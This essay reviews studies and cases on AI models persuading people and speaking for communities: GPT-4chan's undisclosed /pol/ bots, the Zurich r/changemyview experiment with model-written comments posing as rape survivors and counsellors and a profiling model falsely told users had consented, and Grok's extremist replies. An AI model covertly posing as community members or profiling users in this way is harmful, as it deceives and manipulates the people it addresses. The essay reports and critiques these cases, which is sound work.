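Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared models that argued for a side with models that didn't. They have since revised the paper using models from 2026. In their main experiment, 1,523 Americans considered proposals about guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a participant either gave an opinion straight away or first talked to a model for three minutes. The researchers told some models to argue for one side, others only to stay on topic, and one, Claude Sonnet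 4.5, to present both sides. Participants didn't know which instructions a model had.

A model that argued for a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than a model talking naturally did. The models that talked naturally had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked ones that leaned left or right on the topic. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Talking to the model that presented both sides was also not statistically different from talking to no model.

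This last result doesn't prove that balanced answers are harmless. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no effect, but values from 0.84 to 1.27 were compatible with the data. A conversation could also have moved some people left and others right by the same amount. The experiment also didn't measure whether balanced answers made either position seem more respectable, and they could have done so for both without changing the totals.

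Still, the results suggest that whether a model argues for a view matters far more than whether it mentions the view. A model's report of what a community believes falls somewhere between the conditions Aldahoul and colleagues tested. It covers only one side, as advocacy does, but it presents the arguments as somebody else's.

Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek that relate more directly to legitimation. Participants read a message that opposed their view on a policy, such as a case against vaccination for people in favour of vaccines. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the message and others that an AI had, but the text was the same.

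People were more open to the opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI. In a third experiment, they were more willing to share such an argument and look for more information about it. In a fourth, they felt less animosity towards the other side. The researchers think this is because people regard AI as well informed, less biased and less interested in persuading them. Lower animosity isn't necessarily bad, since people who can state an opponent's view well tend to be slightly less hostile.

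Of the studies with models, this one comes closest to measuring legitimation, because willingness to share an argument and a better opinion of its supporters are signs that people find the argument more respectable. But it compared AI with human authors and didn't test whether reading a model's answer raises a view's standing compared with reading nothing. The study also supports the claim that people's trust in chatbots matters, though Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that language models more easily persuaded people who trusted them more.

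A direct test could combine these designs. Some people would read a model's account of why parents refuse the measles vaccine, and others would read about something else. Researchers would ask both groups to estimate how many parents refuse, rate how reasonable those parents are, and say whether they agree with them. They would then offer each person a small payment for agreeing to a donation to a group that opposes compulsory vaccination, with some choices private and others public. If the account increased only public donations, it would have legitimised the view without persuading anybody.

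### Answers, benchmarks and scores

These experiments covered what people read or hear, such as news, arguments and chatbot answers. None tested whether people think better of a view when researchers include it in a benchmark, or when a company publishes a score for how well its model represents that view. Any claim about those effects has to rely on analogy.

Levy's argument applies better to inclusion in a benchmark than to an answer, because researchers do select the communities. But the effect should depend on why people think the researchers selected them. A dataset for training hate-speech filters includes thousands of slurs, and people don't take their inclusion as approval. Chen and colleagues chose pairs of forums because their members disagree, which suggests little about whether either side is respectable. For VAL-Bench, however, Gupta and colleagues looked for disputes in which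 the debate is "legitimate", so someone who finds a topic in that benchmark could reasonably conclude that its designers consider both sides worth hearing.

Hardly anyone outside the field reads lists of benchmark topics, so a group is unlikely to gain much public standing from appearing on one. It might gain some standing with developers, who could treat the list as a guide to which communities matter.

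A published score could reach more people through the news. Suppose a company announces that its model scores 92 per cent at representing vaccine refusers. The score would mean that the model can state their beliefs accurately, but a hurried reader might think that the model agrees with them, or that their beliefs are 92 per cent right. A group of refusers could also advertise the number. Calling the score "accuracy in describing the beliefs of vaccine refusers" would be clumsy but reduce the risk. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same announcement with different wording.

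### What the remedies cost

A developer who worries about legitimising the parents' view could have the model respond in several ways:

- Attribution: "These parents believe that the vaccine can cause autism."
- Stating the factual consensus: the same sentence, followed by "Large studies have found no link."
- Giving the prevalence: the same sentence, followed by the share of parents who refuse the vaccine.
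- Refusal: "I can't help with arguments against vaccination."

Attributing a view to the people who hold it distorts the view least when the user wants a report, where the model can also include their reasons in their own words. It distorts more when the user wants a speech or a character, because people stating their own beliefs don't keep attributing them to a group. Attribution can also make a group sound more united than it is, unless the model adds that some members disagree.

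None of these experiments tested attribution directly, but there is some reason to doubt that it is enough. Koehler describes a study by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) in which people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. Even when they knew that the researchers had picked him for being unusually cruel, they generalised from him to other guards. Readers may similarly remember a vivid argument and pay little attention to whose it is. Attribution could still reduce persuasion by making clear that the model isn't arguing for the view.

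Better evidence supports stating the consensus. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised what most experts think. Studies that Koehler cites also found that such information reduces the effect of false balance, and one found that it worked better with a photograph of the scientists. But Koehler's own participants had exact percentages and the opposing comments still affected them, so the remedy helps but probably doesn't solve the whole problem.

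A model can state the consensus without distorting the parents' view if it first explains that view fully and then adds the correction in its own voice. If it interrupts each reason with a rebuttal, the parents will hardly recognise their case. A benchmark could ask people who hold the view to judge only the account of their beliefs, and score the correction separately for accuracy. Stating the consensus works only for factual claims, such as the one about autism, and not for the dispute over compulsory vaccination.

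Saying how common a view is adds accurate information about the group, so it barely reduces fidelity if good figures exist. But its effect on how acceptable the view seems depends on what the reader believed before. If she thought that a third of parents refuse the vaccine and learns that very few do, the view will seem more marginal. If she thought that almost nobody refuses and learns that more do, it may seem more acceptable. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that in 1968 most White Americans greatly overestimated how many other White people supported racial segregation, so accurate figures might have weakened segregation. In their own experiments, evidence that anti-immigrant views were common made people more willing to act on them openly.

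Levy's objection to misleading evidence doesn't apply when the figure is accurate. Someone who learns that more people choose not to have children than she thought has corrected a mistake, and if the choice then seems more normal to her, it is hard to see what is wrong with that. Accurate figures about hostility to immigrants can still do harm, because people may then feel free to express that hostility, and immigrants have to live with what they say. A developer who withholds the figures for that reason is making a moral judgement about the view and should say so.

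Refusing keeps the model's answer from legitimising the view, but it also leaves the view unrepresented. The user can still find the parents' arguments on a forum, probably without a correction, and the parents can cite the refusal as proof that someone is suppressing them. Refusing also doesn't help the nurse who needs to know what a worried mother will say. Refusal makes more sense when someone asks for a thousand posts in the voices of invented mothers. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models change people's minds when they argue for a side, and readers of those posts wouldn't know that a model had written them.

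## Cases in which models spoke for communities

At least twice, people have used language models to post on forums whose members thought they were talking to each other. In the first case, the model imitated the forum's users. In the second, the accounts claimed to be rape survivors, trauma counsellors and others. In a third case, a company's chatbot learned to express extremist views from the people it was replying to.

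### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had further trained GPT-J, a free language model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous message site 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. According to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022), the posts came from a public dataset of over 134 million. Other researchers had published the dataset to help people study the board.

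Kilcher thought the model represented /pol/ very well. "The model was good, in a terrible sense," he said in the video. He then ran bots on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days (The Gradient, 2022), and users eventually recognised them mainly by how often they posted.

He also released the model, with a demo, on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer describes trying the demo four times with harmless tweets as the opening text. One reply was a single racial slur, and a sentence about climate change produced a conspiracy theory about Jews.

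Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, that anyone could do the same damage with other free models, and that his critics hadn't named one concrete harm. He said the model was useful for research because it slightly outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Vee accepts the result as a fair criticism of TruthfulQA. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote the Gradient article, doesn't think the score means much. Both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so the extra training may just have made the answers more random.

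On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, circulated a public statement condemning the deployment. By 5 July 360 people had signed it, many of them well-known AI researchers. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but said that deceptively posting its output on a forum was not reasonable by any standard. Vee asks whether an "AI community" exists that can set such norms, when a few hundred credentialed researchers are addressing perhaps millions of hobbyists who can download the same tools. Kilcher worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had reviewed his plan.

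Hugging Face's chief executive first said that the company disapproved of the experiment but would keep the model up, with warnings and without the demo, because researchers could learn from it. Within days, after protests, the company restricted access and then removed the model. Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept any conditions. Staff replied that they couldn't find a licence or an access system that would limit use to research, and blocked the model indefinitely. They added that they should have asked him to delay the release. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were available elsewhere.

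### The experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined these arguments using more than 30 accounts and had models write all the comments.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyses 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. For each post, the system generated sixteen replies, had a model pick the best one in a tournament, and posted it after a random delay. In one version, other models first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. In another, the researchers used a copy of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had won deltas, so they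 used the community's own words to persuade its members.

One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found identity claims in 43 per cent of the comments, including ordinary claims such as a job.

The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. In their post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the moderators said they would have refused if asked. They called for an apology and for the university to block publication. They also complained, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

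The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they say that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Their instructions to the profiling model are harder to defend. The researchers falsely told it that the users had "provided informed consent" and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

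The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's position then changed. A spokesperson said the ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The researchers decided not to publish. The university promised an investigation, and the committee planned stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

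Other researchers have since studied persuasion without deceiving a forum. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to take part in a study and then talked to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) came closer to the Zurich design. It assigned participants either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income. The quiet arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Neither study tested persuasion in a public argument among strangers, so the Zurich team could say that its question was different. But the studies make it harder to argue that research on AI persuasion has to involve people who never agreed to it.

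### Grok

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler in replies to users and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. One instruction was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that" in the reply, so Grok could answer an extremist post with an extremist reply.

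The account was openly a chatbot's, so nobody was pretending to be human. For those 16 hours, extremist opinions were among Grok's default answers. Grok wasn't representing neo-Nazis, because users hadn't asked what neo-Nazis think and Grok didn't attribute the views to anyone. Readers therefore had good reason to treat the views as endorsed.

### Four things that "reflect" can mean

Chen and colleagues also use the word "reflect" for what STEER-BENCH measures, but in a much more innocent sense than in xAI's instruction. Still, anyone who wants a model to reflect a community may end up doing any of several things, some worse than others.

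| | GPT-4chan | r/changemyview | STEER-BENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model on the community's words | Yes | Yes, in one version | Yes, to test the method |
| Released material that others can reuse | The model | No model | Questions and training examples |
| Deceived people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asked the community first | No | No | Not reported |

Building the model drew the least criticism. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher who was one of Kilcher's strongest critics, said there was nothing wrong with making a model from 4chan posts and testing it.

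Releasing the model is riskier, because the developer can't control what other people do with it. Kilcher had a point that other free models could also produce abuse, but his model saved a harasser the work of training one. Kurenkov compares the demand for a concrete harm to releasing a malware toolkit and observing a few days later that nobody has shown any damage, which seems right. A release also can't be undone, so the developer has to judge the risk beforehand. A developer has since published two new models, in *GPT4chan Series Release*, trained on 4chan data that excludes /pol/.

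Deception does harm even when the comments are polite and accurate. If a model writes "I am a sexual assault survivor", readers will take the rest of the comment as evidence of what survivors think, when the model only generated it to win the argument. The deception also harms the forum. The research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and, if not, whether r/changemyview could serve its purpose.

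A more accurate model wouldn't have helped in either of the forum cases. Members of a community have more trouble detecting a model that imitates them well, so covert use of a model that scores high on a test like STEER-BENCH can be more dangerous.

### Who may speak for a community?

People may object to someone speaking for them even when nobody is deceived. The philosopher Linda Alcoff discusses an example in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over," saying that her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

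Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how people receive them. Even an accurate account can therefore do harm if a more powerful speaker gives it in place of the people it describes. But she rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because it would let speakers abandon those who can't get a hearing. She wants people who speak for others to question why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, stay accountable, and examine the effects of their words. Because a language model can't be accountable in this sense, its developer has to be.

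It is often unclear who could authorise an account of a community. A church has leaders and an Indigenous nation has a government. The moderators of r/changemyview can turn researchers away, but nobody elected them to say what members believe. Vegans have no one in charge, and people on /pol/ post anonymously.

Describing a group can't require its permission, or historians couldn't write about the Ku Klux Klan. Permission matters more when a model speaks in the first person, as Cameron did, because the model's speech can crowd out real members. The developer should then at least label the speech as a simulation and ask some members whether it is accurate. If the developer plans to pass the model off as a member, consent needs to come from the people it will deceive. They can give it in advance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, everyone consented to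 the study before talking to an unidentified partner.

### Consent for public posts

Chen and colleagues got their Reddit posts through Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. They excluded identifying information and didn't try to identify anyone or link people's posts across forums. This is more care than many researchers report taking. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review that found only 13.9 per cent of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

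The moderators of r/changemyview accept some research on the forum. They contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's tests of how persuasive its models were, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and didn't involve experimenting on anyone. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but wouldn't accept "actively manipulating members".

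People still don't agree to have their words used as training data just by posting them in public. A woman who describes her sterilisation on r/childfree is writing for people who will sympathise, and a downloaded archive may keep her comment after she deletes it. Asking every commenter for permission would be impractical, but researchers could announce the project on the forum and let people opt out.

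Individual consent doesn't deal with harm to a whole group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and in 2010 Arizona State University paid $700,000 to settle the dispute. Cases like this are one reason Indigenous groups want collective control of data about them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (unrelated to the Covid benchmark), whose name stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, an Indigenous nation should have a say in whether a benchmark uses its stories, even if the stories are already online.

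Not every forum should have the same authority. The principles respond to a long history of outsiders taking Indigenous peoples' land and knowledge, and users of /pol/ have no comparable claim. If they could veto research, they could stop researchers from using their posts to build a hate speech filter. Collective benefit is easier to extend to forums. Researchers who build a benchmark from r/childfree could at least show the results to its members and correct any mistakes the members find.

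### When an accurate imitation is dangerous

Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in Egypt and other countries had used fake online profiles to trap gay men. A model that sounded like a member of a private gay forum would make such traps easier to set. STEER-BENCH raises a milder version of the problem. It includes r/abortion, where people seem to discuss their own pregnancies, and some American states ban abortion. A bot that sounded like an experienced member could persuade a woman to reveal where she lives and what she plans to do.

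For such communities, a benchmark maker can ask models what members believe and leave out slang, personal stories and first-person examples. The test would measure less, but it would be less useful to someone who wants to pose as a member. If even the descriptive questions could expose people, the community shouldn't be in a public benchmark.

Some people are in danger from their own community. If a benchmark built from a small religious forum records that two members privately doubt the faith, other members may try to identify them. Statistical agencies often withhold figures based on very few people, and benchmark makers could do the same.

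### Choices for a benchmark maker

Chen and colleagues say that STEER-BENCH is for research only and should not be used for systems that impersonate real individuals, "simulate communities without transparency" or manipulate public opinion. Kilcher's bots would have broken the transparency rule. The Zurich team were researchers, so limiting use to research wouldn't have stopped them. Their accounts would probably have broken the transparency rule too, but not the impersonation rule, because the rape survivor was invented.

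Terms like these are also easy to ignore when anyone can download the data. Kilcher's own documentation for GPT-4chan strongly recommended against deploying it in the real world without strict limits. A benchmark maker could do more:

| Choice | STEER-BENCH | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Member review | Four volunteers familiar with Reddit checked a sample | Ten members of each forum check a sample and say what is missing |
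| Including communities | Expert knowledge, with a model's help | A published rule, with reasons for leaving communities out |
| Disagreement | One right answer per forum | The share of reviewers who accept each answer |
| Training data | Free to download | Available to people who apply and state a purpose |
| Covert simulation | Terms forbid it | Terms also cover invented people, and anyone who breaks them loses access |

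Having forum members review the answers would be affordable. Ten members from each forum in STEER-BENCH would be about 600 people, half as many as Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited for OvertonBench. Ten people can't represent a forum, but they could catch an answer that most members would reject.

Limiting access to the training data would achieve less. STEER-BENCH comes with more than 11,000 examples of how communities answer questions, and the Zurich team showed how a forum's own text can help someone argue with its members. But the forums' posts would still be public, and generating new examples from them takes little effort. Requiring people to fill in a form would mostly deter casual misuse. The case for limiting access is strongest for communities whose members could get hurt.

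Member review risks handing control to gatekeepers. The people most willing to review an answer key may be clergy, activists and moderators, who often want their group to look united. A bishop might strike out the answer that most American Catholics accept contraception. Members of r/childfree might reject a comment from someone who regrets being sterilised, because outsiders often use such stories against them.

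Benchmark makers can reduce this risk by recruiting reviewers individually, including dissenters and people who have recently left, and by letting them comment on answers but not veto them. If the bishop rejects the answer on contraception and most lay Catholics accept it, the benchmark should report both. A benchmark that leaves members out still has gatekeepers. In STEER-BENCH, GPT-4o and a few researchers determined which beliefs were attributed to each forum.

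Review by community members works less well for a closed community whose leaders choose who may talk to outsiders. In that case, the benchmark maker should say who chose the reviewers and describe the result as the group's official teaching rather than its members' beliefs.

Reviewers should have a veto only when an answer could put members in danger. Leaders might abuse it by claiming that any embarrassing answer is dangerous, so a benchmark maker should ask them who could get hurt and how.
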